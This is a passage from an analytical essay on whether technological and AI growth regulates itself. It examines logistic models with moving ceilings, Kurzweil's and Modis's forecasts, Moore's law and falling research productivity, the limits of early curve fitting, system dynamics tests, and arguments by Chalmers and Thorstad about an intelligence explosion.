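Pollution peaked only 4 per cent higher in the run with AI, but it also peaked later. This delay explains part of the large difference at the end of the century, when pollution is falling in both runs. Humanity's ecological footprint, which measures its use of land and of nature's capacity to absorb waste, was about 11 per cent higher with AI in 2100.

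The study presents this as a proof of concept, and its numbers shouldn't be treated as more than that. Its hypothesis, that adding a source of pollution would increase pollution, was very likely to hold. The estimates behind the factors vary widely, and according to the study, every one of them could change tenfold as evidence improves. The study also left out AI's effects on productivity, land and the use of resources, any of which could matter as much as pollution.

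The model has no stock of AI capability or computing capacity, which is its most important omission for the question of whether AI regulates its own growth. Pollution can reduce AI spending only by shrinking the whole economy, and progress in AI can't speed up further progress. Guliyeva and colleagues propose a separate AI sector with its own stocks as future work. They first tried to build one, but gave up because it needed more data and more careful equations than they had.

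## Limits that technology itself moves

The Sussex critics of World3 expected technology to keep raising the limits to growth. The installed-base example can represent this by treating the ceiling K as a second stock, which inventors can raise by opening new sites while installers are still filling the old ones.

### A ceiling that keeps rising

Suppose K starts at 100 sites and grows at a continuous rate of 0.2 a year. The base starts at 1 unit and follows the logistic equation as before:

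dx/dt = 0.5·x·(1 − x/K)

dK/dt = 0.2·K

| Year | Ceiling (sites) | Base (units) | Share of sites filled | Growth rate of the base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 1% | 49.5% |
| 8 | 495 | 47 | 9% | 45% |
| 16 | 2,453 | 991 | 40% | 30% |
| 24 | 12,151 | 6,983 | 57% | 21% |
| 30 | 40,343 | 24,031 | 60% | 20% |

At first the base grows faster than the ceiling, so the sites fill up and growth slows. It stops slowing when the base and the ceiling grow at the same rate:

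0.5·(1 − share filled) = 0.2

This gives a share of 60 per cent. From then on the base grows at 0.2 a year, and four sites in ten are always empty.

Richerson and Boyd, in *Homage to Malthus, Ricardo, and Boserup*, use the same equation for human populations, with a ceiling, K, that depends on technology. They conclude that how fast technology raises K must normally control long-run population growth. They call the spare capacity per person "prosperity", which is larger when K rises faster. In the example, a ceiling that grows at 0.4 a year leaves 80 per cent of the sites empty. If the ceiling grows faster than 0.5 a year, the base grows at almost 0.5 a year and the share of filled sites shrinks towards zero.

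In the models so far, the ceiling rises independently of the population. *Population dynamics with nonlinear delayed carrying capacity* (2014) distinguishes these from models in which the population itself raises or lowers its ceiling. The simplest model of the second kind makes K a fixed multiple of x. If there are always twice as many sites as units, the bracket in the logistic equation is always 1 − 1/2, and the base grows exponentially at 0.25 a year. With five times as many sites, it grows at 0.4 a year.

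The growth rate cannot exceed 0.5 in either case, because x/K is positive and the bracket is therefore always less than 1. A rising ceiling weakens the balancing loop, but at most it removes that loop's effect, which leaves the reinforcing loop running at its own rate. The growth rate can keep rising without limit only if r itself rises, for example because each unit persuades more and more people a year.

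This result depends on how the equation is written, though. DASIL, a data-analysis lab at Grinnell College, offers a calculator for a population model by Joel Cohen, in which growth depends on the number of free places instead of the share. For the installed base, that would be

dx/dt = 0.005·x·(K − x)

With K fixed at 100, this is the same logistic equation as before. But if each new unit opens up two new sites, the number of empty sites keeps growing, installation speeds up, and the base becomes infinite after about 9.4 years. With the same two sites per unit, growth in the share-based equation settles at a rate of 0.25 a year. In Cohen's version, raising the ceiling also raises r, although no symbol in the equation shows this.

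The right version depends on how people come to buy. If each unit gets a fixed number of visitors a year, and only visitors with an empty site buy a unit, the share of sites that are empty matters. If owners look for empty sites and find more when more exist, the number of empty sites matters. I. J. Good's intelligence explosion requires something like the second version.

### Growth in steps

New sites usually take time to open up. Yukalov, Yukalova and Sornette (2009), in *Punctuated Evolution due to Delayed Carrying Capacity*, give the ceiling a natural part and a part that the population created some time ago:

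K = A + B·x(t − delay)

If A is 100 sites and each unit eventually creates half a site (B = 0.5), the base levels off at 200, because 200 units create the extra 100 sites they need. With B = 0.9, it levels off at 1,000. Above B = 1, it cannot level off and grows exponentially on average.

With a long delay, the base grows in steps. If each unit creates two sites after 20 years, growth almost stops at 102 units around year 20, speeds up again, and almost stops near 300 around year 40. In year 20, the figures would look like a finished S-curve with a ceiling of about 102, even though growth was about to pick up.

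Meyer and Ausubel (1999), in *Carrying capacity*, use a model in which the ceiling follows an S-curve of its own as people invent and adopt technologies that lift it. Suppose K rises from 100 to 500 sites along a logistic curve with its midpoint in year 30 and a growth constant of 0.5:

| Year | Ceiling (sites) | Base (units) | Growth rate of the base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 60 | 20% |
| 20 | 103 | 101 | 0.9% |
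| 25 | 130 | 115 | 5.9% |
| 30 | 300 | 205 | 15.8% |
| 35 | 470 | 393 | 8.1% |
| 40 | 497 | 483 | 1.5% |

Between years 20 and 30 the growth rate rises from 0.9 to 15.8 per cent, while r stays at 0.5 throughout. The base is only returning towards a rate it had already reached in its first years, although the rise looks like faster-than-exponential growth.

Technology may also have repeatedly raised the limit on human population. Marchetti, Ausubel and Meyer (1996) found that the population's growth rate kept rising until around 1970, as it does on von Foerster's curve. But a series of rising limits could also produce centuries of acceleration, as long as people were having fewer surviving children than was biologically possible. That would explain the historical curve without implying a singularity.

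Meyer and Ausubel tested their model on England and Japan. Each country's population history fits two pulses of growth with one change in the limit between them. They write that the two cases "appear to verify the model". This is weak evidence, since a second pulse adds at least three adjustable constants (its date, height and speed), which make a good fit much easier to get. Estimating the limit separately, say from farm output, and then checking whether population followed it would be more convincing. The model also can't predict a third pulse, because its limit changes on a fixed schedule rather than in response to the population.

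### Kurzweil's stacked curves

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001) accepts that each particular approach to a technology, or paradigm, follows an S-curve. But he argues that a new paradigm always takes over when the old one nears its limit, so together the curves form a continuing exponential. In a piece on Edge, an online magazine, he gives the example of the vacuum tube, which engineers made smaller and smaller until that approach reached its limit.

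Ray Kurzweil's main evidence is a chart of 49 famous calculators and computers, showing how many instructions per second $1,000 bought. The machines span five paradigms: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the time he was writing. Growth therefore sped up through the changes of paradigm. He expected the fifth paradigm to end by 2019, when transistors would be only a few atoms wide, and to be replaced by three-dimensional circuits.

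Kurzweil considers the objection that exponential growth always runs out of resources, as when rabbits multiply in a new habitat. He replies that technology's main resources are its own earlier products, such as software for designing the next computer, and the variety of its surroundings, including human ingenuity and changing markets. He accepts that matter and energy set a final limit, but doesn't expect growth to approach it this century.

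Growth stays exponential only if each new paradigm arrives on time and raises the ceiling enough. If ceilings of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 units arrive 15 years apart, growth averages about 0.15 a year. If the ceilings are instead 100, 200 and 300, growth is linear, even though a new technology raises the limit each time.

Kurzweil's equations can't settle whether future paradigms will meet these conditions, because they contain no S-curves. They have a stock of knowledge about how to build computers, W. Computing power per dollar is proportional to W, and W grows in proportion to computing power, which gives ordinary exponential growth. To get acceleration, he multiplies the flow of knowledge by spending on computing, N, and has N grow exponentially:

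dW/dt = constant × N × W

(The formula he derives from this has an exponent proportional to t², which is slower than his model really grows. The curve he fits to the data is doubly exponential, as it should be.)

The acceleration has to come from a rising r, and r rises because people spend more. His model works only if each extra dollar is as productive as the last, however much is already known.

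### Modis's larger curve

Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster, also thinks that S-curves follow one another, but he thinks they add up to a bigger S-curve. About twenty years ago he used thirteen sources to compile 28 milestones, from the Big Bang to the Internet. Kurzweil used the same milestones in a 2005 book as evidence of acceleration.

Modis assumed that all 28 milestones were equally important. He defined the complexity each one added as its importance divided by the time until the next, so milestones in quick succession add the most. He then fitted a logistic curve to the running total, which put the 28th milestone at 50.1 per cent of the final ceiling. If that is right, complexity has reached about half its ceiling, and the gaps between milestones should now get longer.

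Modis (2024), in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, compares this forecast with that of an exponential curve:

| Milestone | Exponential forecast | Logistic forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 2009 | 2033 |
| 30 | 2015 | 2078 |
| 31 | 2018 | 2146 |
| 32 | 2020 | 2270 |
| 33 | 2021 | 2515 |

By his count, none of the five has happened. He writes that there have been many smaller ones, but nothing like the Internet, DNA or nuclear energy.

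The exponential curve he rejects is a much more extreme forecast than its name suggests, because it is exponential in the milestone's position in the sequence, not in time. Each gap between milestones is less than half as long as the one before, so infinitely many milestones should have arrived by about 2022. In calendar time that is hyperbolic growth, like von Foerster's population curve. Kurzweil expects growth rates to stay finite, so he isn't committed to this curve, and this test doesn't count against ordinary exponential growth.

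The evidence for a ceiling is also weak. Modis acknowledges that the logistic and exponential curves describe the past about equally well, except that the exponential overestimates the most recent value. A logistic curve is nearly exponential until it gets close to its midpoint, so the early milestones provide almost no information about where the ceiling is. The result therefore depends heavily on the last one or two gaps between milestones.

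Those gaps depend on what counts as a milestone. Number 27 combines the structure of DNA, the transistor, nuclear energy, the Second World War and Sputnik, and splitting it up would produce much shorter gaps. Modis suggests that number 29, due around 2033, could be a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics, bioengineering and other fields. Anyone who thinks AI was already a milestone several years ago would date number 29 earlier. One of his sources, the chemist Paul Boyer, supplied two future milestones, in which humans first devastate the environment and then disappear. There is no agreed rule for choosing among such lists, and the importance of an event often becomes clear only decades later, so a count of zero since the 1990s is weak evidence.

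### The researchers behind Moore's law

Computer chips make a better test because transistor counts and research budgets are measurable. Moore's law, named after Gordon Moore of Intel, is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. That is a continuous growth rate of about 0.35 a year.

Engineers kept Moore's law going by replacing one approach with another, much as Kurzweil describes. *A Universal Multi-Hierarchy Figure-of-Merit for On-Chip Computing and Communications* (2016) recounts that clock speeds stopped rising around 2006 because of leaking current and heat, and designers turned to chips that do many things in parallel. The industry also changed what it meant by Moore's law, from the number of components to the size and speed of transistors. The law has therefore lasted partly because its definition is flexible, which is also a weakness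 of Modis's milestones. All About Industries' *Why TSMC is not only relying on transistor size* describes a change in the transistors themselves. For its newest generation, N2, the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC is replacing fin-shaped transistors with stacked sheets that the gate surrounds on every side.

Doubling chip density now requires much more research effort than it once did, which transistor counts alone don't show. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) calculate in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that it takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

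In the 2017 working-paper version of "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?", Bloom and colleagues measure research effort by spending rather than headcount. They add up the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers and divide it by the wages of highly skilled workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. This number rose 18-fold from 1971 to 2014. They assume that transistor counts grew at a steady 35 per cent a year over that period, so each researcher's contribution to that growth fell 18-fold, or 6.8 per cent a year.

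The decline remains under each of the following assumptions, but its size depends on whose research counts and how much of it is duplicated. Narrower and broader measures of the industry give a factor of 8 to 26. For Intel alone the factor is 347, but that mostly reflects the company's growth from a tiny base in 1971. Some of the extra researchers may also have duplicated each other's work. If ideas increase only with the three-quarter power of the number of researchers, the 18-fold decline becomes about ninefold.

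This is a serious problem for the assumption in Kurzweil's equations. If extra effort had stayed as productive as it was in 1971, the growth rate would also have risen 18-fold, and transistor counts would have been doubling about every six weeks by 2014. The comparison is close enough to cast doubt on his model, though it isn't an exact test because his N covers all spending on computing and not just chip research.

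Kurzweil could answer that returns fall within each paradigm and recover when the next one arrives. Bloom and colleagues consider a version of this argument, in which steam, electricity, engines, semiconductors and gene editing drive growth in succession. If so, research productivity across the whole economy should hold steady. They find that it has fallen by a factor of 41 in the United States since the 1930s. Research effort rose 23-fold, while productivity growth fell by a little less than half.

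The economy-wide figure is more open to dispute than the figure for chips. *Is Our Research Productivity In Decline?* (2022) treats the question as unresolved and cites a critique by Alexey Guzey, who argues that nobody should use total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) to measure innovation. His objection applies to the economy-wide factor of 41 but not to the transistor counts.

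### A limit that moves at a price

Chip engineers got past one limit after another, and the transistor count rose about three-million-fold in 43 years. But each of the roughly 21 doublings took, on average, 14 per cent more research effort than the one before. This is a balancing loop that growth strengthens, since every advance uses up some of the easier ideas. The effect didn't show in the growth rate because the industry kept adding researchers.

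If the industry had stopped adding researchers in 2014, and each doubling had continued to make the next one 14 per cent harder, the growth described by Moore's law would have continued without a ceiling but at an ever lower percentage rate. The exponent p in the earlier equation dx/dt = r·x^p would have been about 0.8. After ten more doublings, the next would have taken about eight years instead of two.

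A fixed number of researchers would therefore have produced mild self-regulation. The actual outcome depended on research effort growing by almost 7 per cent a year, which can't continue indefinitely if the researchers are human. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) raises the possibility that AI could do the research and more than make up for the growing difficulty of research.

More recent reports suggest that moving the limit is still getting harder. *Interconnects Beyond Copper, 1,000 CFETs, SK Hynix Next-Gen NAND, 2D Materials* (Wong, Koch and Chiang, 2026) says that improvements in chip density, power use and cost have "slowed to a crawl", with huge research efforts producing small gains. Transistors are still shrinking seven years after Kurzweil expected them to stop, but not by much. According to Index.vn's *TSMC to begin mass production of A16 chip in Q4 2026*, TSMC's A16 process will fit about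 10 per cent more transistors into the same area than the refined version of N2, and A13, due in 2029, will make chips about 6 per cent smaller. These are partly refinements of existing generations, so they understate what a completely new generation brings. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* adds that TSMC now lists A16 for 2027 instead of 2026.

Cost has changed more clearly than density. Hutcheson (2025), who championed Moore's Law for more than 40 years, declares it dead in *Moore's Law is dead. Long live Moore's Law* because the cost of a given area of silicon is rising faster than the number of transistors that fit on it. Bajarin (2026), a consultant, dates the change a little differently in *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, finding that the cost per transistor had been almost flat for years and is now rising with the N2 and A16 process nodes.

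Hutcheson explains that Moore saw his law as one of supply and demand, in which cheaper transistors would create new demand. The sales then helped pay for the next round of research, which closed a reinforcing loop. If transistors no longer get cheaper, falling prices can't create that demand, and the research money has to come from customers who will buy more chips at higher prices. There are plenty of such customers at the moment. Wong and colleagues describe the current boom as the biggest the industry has ever seen, with chipmakers unable to build factories fast enough.

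## Building a growth model and testing it

Transistor counts have grown steadily while each researcher's contribution to that growth has fallen steeply, so anyone who wants to show that a technology will level off must first choose which quantity to model. The modeller must also choose the model's boundary, the feedback loops inside it, the form of each limit, the delays and the parameter values. Any of these choices can determine the result before anyone runs the model.

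### Choices that decide the answer

The growth pattern found in patent data depends on what is measured and which curve is fitted. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) describes the number of US patents as growing exponentially. *On singularities in combination-driven models of technological innovation* (2014) fits hyperbolic growth to the years after 1980. *Strategic forecasting of internet of things technologies* (2023) fits a logistic curve to patents on everyday devices that connect to a network. *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time* (2024) measures the knowledge in 213 million publications and 7.6 million US patents, rather than the number of documents, and finds linear growth.

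These results don't all conflict, because the studies measure different things over different periods. But in two of them, the method determined part of the conclusion. The hyperbolic fit fixed the year of the singularity in advance and estimated only the other two constants from the data. A logistic fit always returns a ceiling, whether or not the technology has one. The internet of things study acknowledges that its curve assumes a single turning point and a gradual approach to saturation.

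Fitting a curve to cumulative totals can have the same effect. Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, fitted Microsoft's revenue in two ways and got "dramatically different" forecasts. An S-curve for quarterly revenue levels off while the company is still earning, but one for total revenue since the company's founding can level off only if quarterly revenue falls to zero. Modis tells forecasters to choose between them by asking whether Microsoft is a passing phenomenon or here to stay, so they have to decide the company's fate before they forecast it. He preferred the curve for total revenue and thought Microsoft's market could well be half full, which would put its quarterly revenue near its peak in 2007.

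The model's boundary, which separates what it calculates from what it takes as input, matters just as much. *Appropriate Summary Statistics for Evaluating the Historical Fit of System Dynamics Models* (Sterman, 1983) describes a model of energy and the American economy from 1950 to 2050. It calculates wages, investment and energy use from its own feedback loops and takes technological progress as an input. That suited its purpose of studying how higher energy prices affect growth, but the model couldn't show that technology regulates itself, because progress would slow only if Sterman entered a slower rate.

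Modellers can also add a loop to get the curve they need. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* treats new patents as combinations of existing technologies, which by itself would give hyperbolic growth. Because the actual counts grow exponentially, the paper adds an ageing process that slows growth. Ageing may well be real, but if it was added to fit the patent counts, those counts are not evidence for it.

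Leaving something out of a model can be just as decisive. With a ceiling of 100 units and no delay, the installed base can never pass 100, so a modeller who omits the delay rules out overshoot by assumption. With two-year-old information, the installed base peaked at 128.

### Why early data cannot fix the ceiling

Suppose the modeller gets all of this right and only needs to find K. The installed base starts at 1 unit, and r is 0.5 a year.

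| | After 4 years | After 12 years |
|---|---|---|
| No ceiling | 7.39 | 403 |
| Ceiling of 1,000 | 7.34 | 288 |
| Ceiling of 100 | 6.95 | 80 |

After four years the largest difference is 6 per cent, and by year 12 it is fivefold. Even the 6 per cent overstates how easily four years of data can distinguish the curves, because it assumes that the modeller already knows r. With a ceiling of 100, the yearly counts are 1, 1.64, 2.67, 4.33 and 6.95. Exponential growth at 0.485 a year gives 1, 1.62, 2.64, 4.28 and 6.95, always within 1.4 per cent of those counts.

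In theory, three exact counts are enough to find the ceiling of a logistic curve. If the counts are equally spaced in time, and y₀, y₁ and y₂ stand for 1 divided by each count, then

1/K = (y₀·y₂ − y₁²)/(y₀ + y₂ − 2·y₁)

The table shows what happens to this estimate if the last count is slightly wrong and the true ceiling is 100:

| Error in the last count | Ceiling from years 0, 2 and 4 | Ceiling from years 0, 6 and 12 |
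|---|---|---|
| 5% too low | 35 | 93 |
| None | 100 | 100 |
| 2% too high | 347 | 103 |
| 5% too high | No ceiling | 107 |

With the early counts, the numerator is 0.1440 − 0.1400, so a slight error in either number changes it greatly. By year 12, when the base has filled 80 per cent of its sites, the same errors hardly matter, but most people can already see the slowdown without a model.

The balancing loop may also have a different form. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) describes S-curves that grow exactly exponentially until the halfway point. If the installed base grew like that, ceilings of 100 and 1,000 would produce identical counts until the base reached 50 units, after 7.8 years, so even unlimited perfect data from those years could not show which ceiling applied. Early data can be similarly uninformative when enthusiasts buy a technology first,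 because their purchases reveal little about how more cautious people will behave.

Early fits also tend to set the ceiling too low. Sandberg and colleagues find that a fit made before the midpoint tends to put the ceiling at about twice the current level, and they recommend treating that figure as a lower bound. (If growth meets strong resistance early on, it may be an upper bound.) They cite a study from July 2020 that predicted a total of 14.12 million Covid-19 infections worldwide. By September 2021 there had been at least ten times as many.

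Their main remedy is to learn more about the process behind the curve. In one trial, they took five noisy points from a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, estimated the ceiling, and repeated this 500 times. Knowing the growth rate moved the average estimate from 0.88 to 1.04, but it also widened the spread of the estimates from 0.14 to 0.19, so a typical single estimate was no closer to the true ceiling. The trial also assumed from the start that the ceiling lay between 0 and 2, a range whose midpoint is the true value.

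In *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, Alain Debecker and Modis (1994) fitted about 35,000 S-curves to simulated data to measure how large the errors are when growth really is logistic. If the data cover at least half the curve and each point is accurate to within 10 per cent, the error in the estimated ceiling is below 20 per cent with 90 per cent confidence. (The 2007 article puts the confidence at 95 per cent.) But nobody can tell whether the data cover half the curve without already knowing the ceiling. After four years, an installed base with a ceiling of 100 has reached 7 per cent of that ceiling.

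Modis writes that all fitting programs tend to set the ceiling too low. To compensate, he fits the data several times with different weights and keeps the fit with the highest ceiling. Even so, his forecast for American Nobel laureates proved 18 per cent too low ten years later. He replies that he was unlucky and that the error was within the expected margin. That is a fair defence of one forecast, but the error was in the direction he had tried to correct for.

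### Tests that can refute a model

If a curve's fit can't settle the matter, the modeller needs other tests. *Levels of Confidence in System Dynamics Modeling* recounts that Forrester and Peter Senge proposed 17 of them in 1980, covering a model's structure, its behaviour and the policies it recommends. Sterman lists the question that each one asks. Five of them are especially useful for growth models:

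| Test | Question | Example of what it can refute |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | Does each equation agree with what people know about the system? | Growth by imitation, if most buyers had never seen a unit |
| Units | Do the units match, without constants that mean nothing in reality? | A flow of 0.5·x^1.5, if nobody can say what "per square root of a unit" means |
| Extreme conditions | Does each equation make sense at extreme values? | The logistic equation for a product on sale in shops, because it gives no sales until someone owns one |
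| Behaviour reproduction | Do the model's own loops produce the observed pattern? | Exponential growth, once yearly installations have peaked |
| Sensitivity | Does the result survive plausible changes in the constants? | A forecast of 80 units in year 12, if the ceiling could be 100 or 1,000 |

A model can pass any of these tests and still be wrong. For example, an equation with matching units may describe a cause that doesn't exist. A result can also hold under every change in the constants because the modeller left out the feedback loop that would have overturned it.

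In *Model validation in System Dynamics*, Barlas (1994) says that a modeller should check the equations first, then how the model behaves under extreme or altered conditions, and only then how well it reproduces history. He argues that because a system dynamics model is meant to explain causes, it fails if one equation contradicts a known cause, even if the model's output matches the data.

Sterman calls historical fit a necessary but weak test, because a modeller can fit any data as closely as required. He therefore looks at where the errors come from as well as how large they are. In his energy model, the root mean square error for private investment was 11.7 per cent, and almost 90 per cent of the squared error came from point-by-point mismatches. This didn't worry him, because the model deliberately leaves out the business cycle. The error for energy prices was 14 per cent, and more than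 half of the squared error was a consistent bias, partly because the model didn't reproduce all of a long fall in prices before 1970. Sterman could have adjusted the model to reproduce that fall, but he thought this wouldn't increase confidence in the model.

Growth curves are especially hard to test. Barlas considers it practically impossible to apply standard statistics to incomplete S-shaped growth, and suggests comparing visible features, such as the number of turning points. But an S-curve has no turning point before its midpoint. He also warns that failing to find a difference between a model and the data is weak evidence for the model. In year four, the model with a ceiling of 100 and the model with exponential growth at 0.485 a year would both pass.

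Comparing two regions with different numbers of suitable sites can reveal more than a longer series from one region. If filled sites cause the slowdown, growth in a region with only 50 suitable sites should slow at half the number of units. Changing the conditions is also more informative for the earlier formula and timetable, which produced the same curve.

### A model fitted to patent filings

Dolgonosov (2026), in *Autocatalytic knowledge dynamics in the AI era*, models how a whole civilisation produces knowledge. "Autocatalytic" means that knowledge helps to create more knowledge, which is a reinforcing loop. If v is the amount of knowledge produced per year, then

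dv/dt = a·v²·(1 − b·v) − c·v

If a·v² were the only term, production would grow hyperbolically. The constant b represents scarce resources and environmental limits, and c represents losses from obsolescence, false information and resistance to new ideas.

Dolgonosov applies the model to international patent applications, with a = 0.833 per million applications, b = 3.33 years per million and c = 0.01 a year. Production is constant when a·v·(1 − b·v) = c, which has two solutions, about 12,500 and 287,500 applications a year. They separate the model's three outcomes:

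| Applications a year at the start | What happens |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 12,500 | Production falls to zero, which Dolgonosov calls collapse |
| 12,500 to 287,500 | Production rises to 287,500 |
| More than 287,500 | Production falls to 287,500 |

If 4·b·c is greater than a, there are no solutions and production always falls to zero.

Even on the plateau, only yearly production levels off. The stock of knowledge keeps growing by the same amount every year.

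The units match, but the structure is doubtful. Obsolescence should drain the stock of knowledge, but c·v instead reduces the rate of production, and the stock in this model can never shrink. The equation also fails if production stops for a single year, because v then stays at zero forever, even though all the accumulated knowledge is still there. Nobel prizes stopped during the Second World War, as Modis mentions, and then resumed.

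The arithmetic also has a problem. Dolgonosov starts the model in 1900 with 15,000 applications a year. At that level, the reinforcing loop raises production by 1.19 per cent a year and losses lower it by 1 per cent, leaving growth of only 0.19 per cent. Stepping through the equation from there gives about 25,000 applications in 2020, while actual filings levelled off at around 300,000. The likely cause is the solution printed in the paper, which contains 1/(2μ) where the integration gives 1/μ (μ is b·c/a, or 0.04). The printed formula gives about 265,000 for 2020, so the published curve probably comes from it and doesn't solve the equation.

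Starting with 20,000 applications in 1900 would bring the equation's figure for 2020 back above 250,000. The data can't rule out this starting value, because the filings begin in 1978. But it is a weakness that the fit can be restored so easily by changing an unmeasured number.

The other constants have little independent support either. Dolgonosov takes b from the plateau in filings, so the model can't be evidence for that plateau. He sets c from a rough guess that technologies last about 100 years. With the original start of 15,000 and the other constants unchanged, a lifetime of less than 84 years turns growth into collapse. With a start of 20,000, the threshold is 64 years. If the lifetime is below 16 years, production collapses from any start.

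He also leaves out the filings from 1978 to 1997, arguing that it takes time for a new archive's filings to reflect total knowledge production. That is plausible, but he chose the two-decade period by comparing the data with the model, so a good fit to the remaining years is weaker evidence for the model.

Dolgonosov expects AI to end the plateau by raising a. But in his equation, raising a can lift the plateau only from 287,500 to about 300,000, because production above 1/b always falls. Filings can rise much further only if b also gets smaller. In a longer-term version of the model, all three constants change as knowledge accumulates, and production eventually falls to zero if the brakes b and c together grow faster than a. He acknowledges that the data needed to calibrate this version don't exist yet. In his example, production appears to level off and then collapses after about 2.1 million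 units of time, which would be 8.4 million years at the four years per unit he uses for patents.

A smaller b can account for a renewed rise in filings, the present constants for a plateau, and a larger c for a fall. To make the model refutable, Dolgonosov would have to measure at least one of these constants separately from the filings and state its value in advance.

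## The argument that technological growth regulates itself

Dolgonosov wrote his model as an equation, so readers can check what it assumes. Most people who expect technology to slow its own growth argue in words, and readers have to work out what assumptions the slowdown depends on.

### Versions of the argument

Modis has made the argument most often, starting with a 2006 critique of Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*. Modis (2012) sums it up in a heading in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*: "There are No Exponentials. There are Only S-Curves". He treats the logistic equation as a law of natural growth, and he concludes that every exponential trend is the early part of an S-curve and cannot grow without limit. He also argues that society is "capable of auto-regulating" dangerous trends, mostly without anyone intending it. His examples are car accidents, AIDS, nuclear energy and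 world population.

Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, explicitly appeals to system dynamics in *Resisting Reduction* (2017). MIT Media Lab's *JoDS Issue 3*, which announced a journal issue on the essay's themes, also lists system dynamics among its inspirations. In *Designing our Complex Future with Machines*, Ito's own posting of the essay, he writes that people in system dynamics see an exponential curve as a reinforcing loop without limits. He thinks most people outside the "singularity bubble" believe that "nature adapts and self-regulates and that even pandemics will run their course". His model is the Earth's ecosystem, in which organisms evolved to use what others produced, and the resulting web of exchanges keeps conditions fairly stable.

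A contributor to an online forum also set out a version about AI safety, making it as strong as possible without believing it. If extra intelligence brings diminishing returns, no AI system gets far ahead of the others. Many systems of similar ability then have to trade with each other and with people, and a system that harmed people would lose its trading partners.

The philosopher David Thorstad makes a more cautious case in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), which examines the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He gives reasons to doubt that AI's growth can keep accelerating for long enough to make this happen, and concludes that people who expect it need to provide much better evidence. He cites Modis on how often fast growth flattens out, but doesn't claim that AI must follow an S-curve.

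### Five premises and two conclusions

To get from feedback loops to reassurance, the argument needs five premises:

1. Technological growth comes from reinforcing loops.
2. Every such loop eventually meets a limit.
3. Growth itself strengthens the limit's effect.
4. This brake acts in time.
5. The limit binds below the level that matters, and it doesn't move away.

The first two premises imply only the weaker conclusion, that growth ends somewhere. It could end in a collapse, or at a level far beyond anything people have experienced. Adding the third premise makes the slowdown self-regulation, but does not establish how much damage comes first.

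The strong conclusion is that growth will slow soon and smoothly, so nobody needs to do much about it. This conclusion requires all five premises. "Soon" depends on where the limit is, and "smoothly" depends on the brake acting in time.

A writer can easily defend the weak conclusion and then rely on the strong one. In *There Will Be No Singularity*, Modis starts from the claim that every real exponential is part of an S-curve. A few paragraphs later, he writes that he can't think of any growth process today that warrants "particular concern".

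### How strong the reinforcing loop is

The two sides mostly agree that technology feeds its own growth. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers gives the most careful account of Good's loop, in which machines design better machines. He points out that the loop depends on what he calls the proportionality thesis, the claim that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems.

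If each generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than its designer, a hundredfold increase takes 49 generations. Chalmers's argument applies to any ability, such as programming, if having more of it makes a system proportionately better at building systems with that ability. It therefore doesn't require a single quantity called intelligence. Other abilities, such as scientific reasoning, would then improve to the extent that they correlate with the first.

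His support for the thesis is brief. He points out that the gap in intelligence between Alan Turing and an average person was fairly small, yet Turing helped to design the computer, while an average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is a single observation from the earliest days of computing, when the easiest ideas were still available, so it can't show that returns stay high through many generations. He adds that some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing but worse at designing machines, so it is a mistake to treat design ability as intelligence in this example.

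Both objections are fair, but the first also applies to anyone who expects an S-curve, since a few early observations can't show where returns will fall to nothing either. Thorstad avoids this problem by leaving the location of the limit open, but Modis does not.

Growth can also come from outside the loop. If governments double their research budgets because they fear each other, a technology's growth can speed up even though its own feedback is weak. A modeller can include governments in the model, but the technology's growth then depends on a rivalry that may not follow an S-shaped curve.

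### Every exponential ends somewhere

Hardly anyone disputes that growth has limits. Chalmers accepts that the laws of physics rule out infinite speed and intelligence, and he writes that "most feedback loops in nature run out of steam" because they lack resources such as energy. But he expects the available energy to last for many generations of machines.

Modis fitted curves to the total amount of oil the United States had produced since 1859. Up to 1951, an exponential fitted about as well as a logistic curve, but after that it fitted worse and worse. So growth that will eventually slow can look exponential for almost a century.

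Diminishing returns do not prove that growth has a limit, though people often take them to. Chalmers considers a case in which one generation of machines is 10 per cent better than the last, the next 5 per cent better, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. The total improvement never exceeds about 21 per cent, however many generations follow. If the gains are instead 10 per cent, then a half of that, a third, a quarter, and so on, returns still diminish every time, but there is no ceiling, although the machines take about 620 generations to double in ability. Anyone who argues from diminishing returns to a limit therefore has to specify how quickly returns diminish.

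Diminishing returns don't rule out acceleration. In the discussion below Harris's *Summary* (2024) of Thorstad's paper, Jaime Sevilla of the research institute Epoch AI points to standard models of economic growth. These models assume that ideas get harder to find, but they still predict hyperbolic growth if AI can do most economically useful work and the economy can turn its output into more AI workers. The extra workers more than make up for the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

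Thorstad replied that he had never considered diminishing returns decisive, because anyone can overcome them by assuming stronger growth elsewhere. He objects that nobody has shown this stronger growth to be likely. It is reasonable to ask for that evidence, but the size of the feedback loop remains an open question, and it cannot be worked out from a general law about S-curves.

In practice, the growth rate can matter more than the existence of a limit. Thorstad calculates that intelligence growing at 2 per cent a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. If it doubled every two years, the same increase would take 20 years. People would have more time to prepare under slow exponential growth with no limit than under fast S-curve growth with a high limit.

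### Whether growth strengthens its own brake

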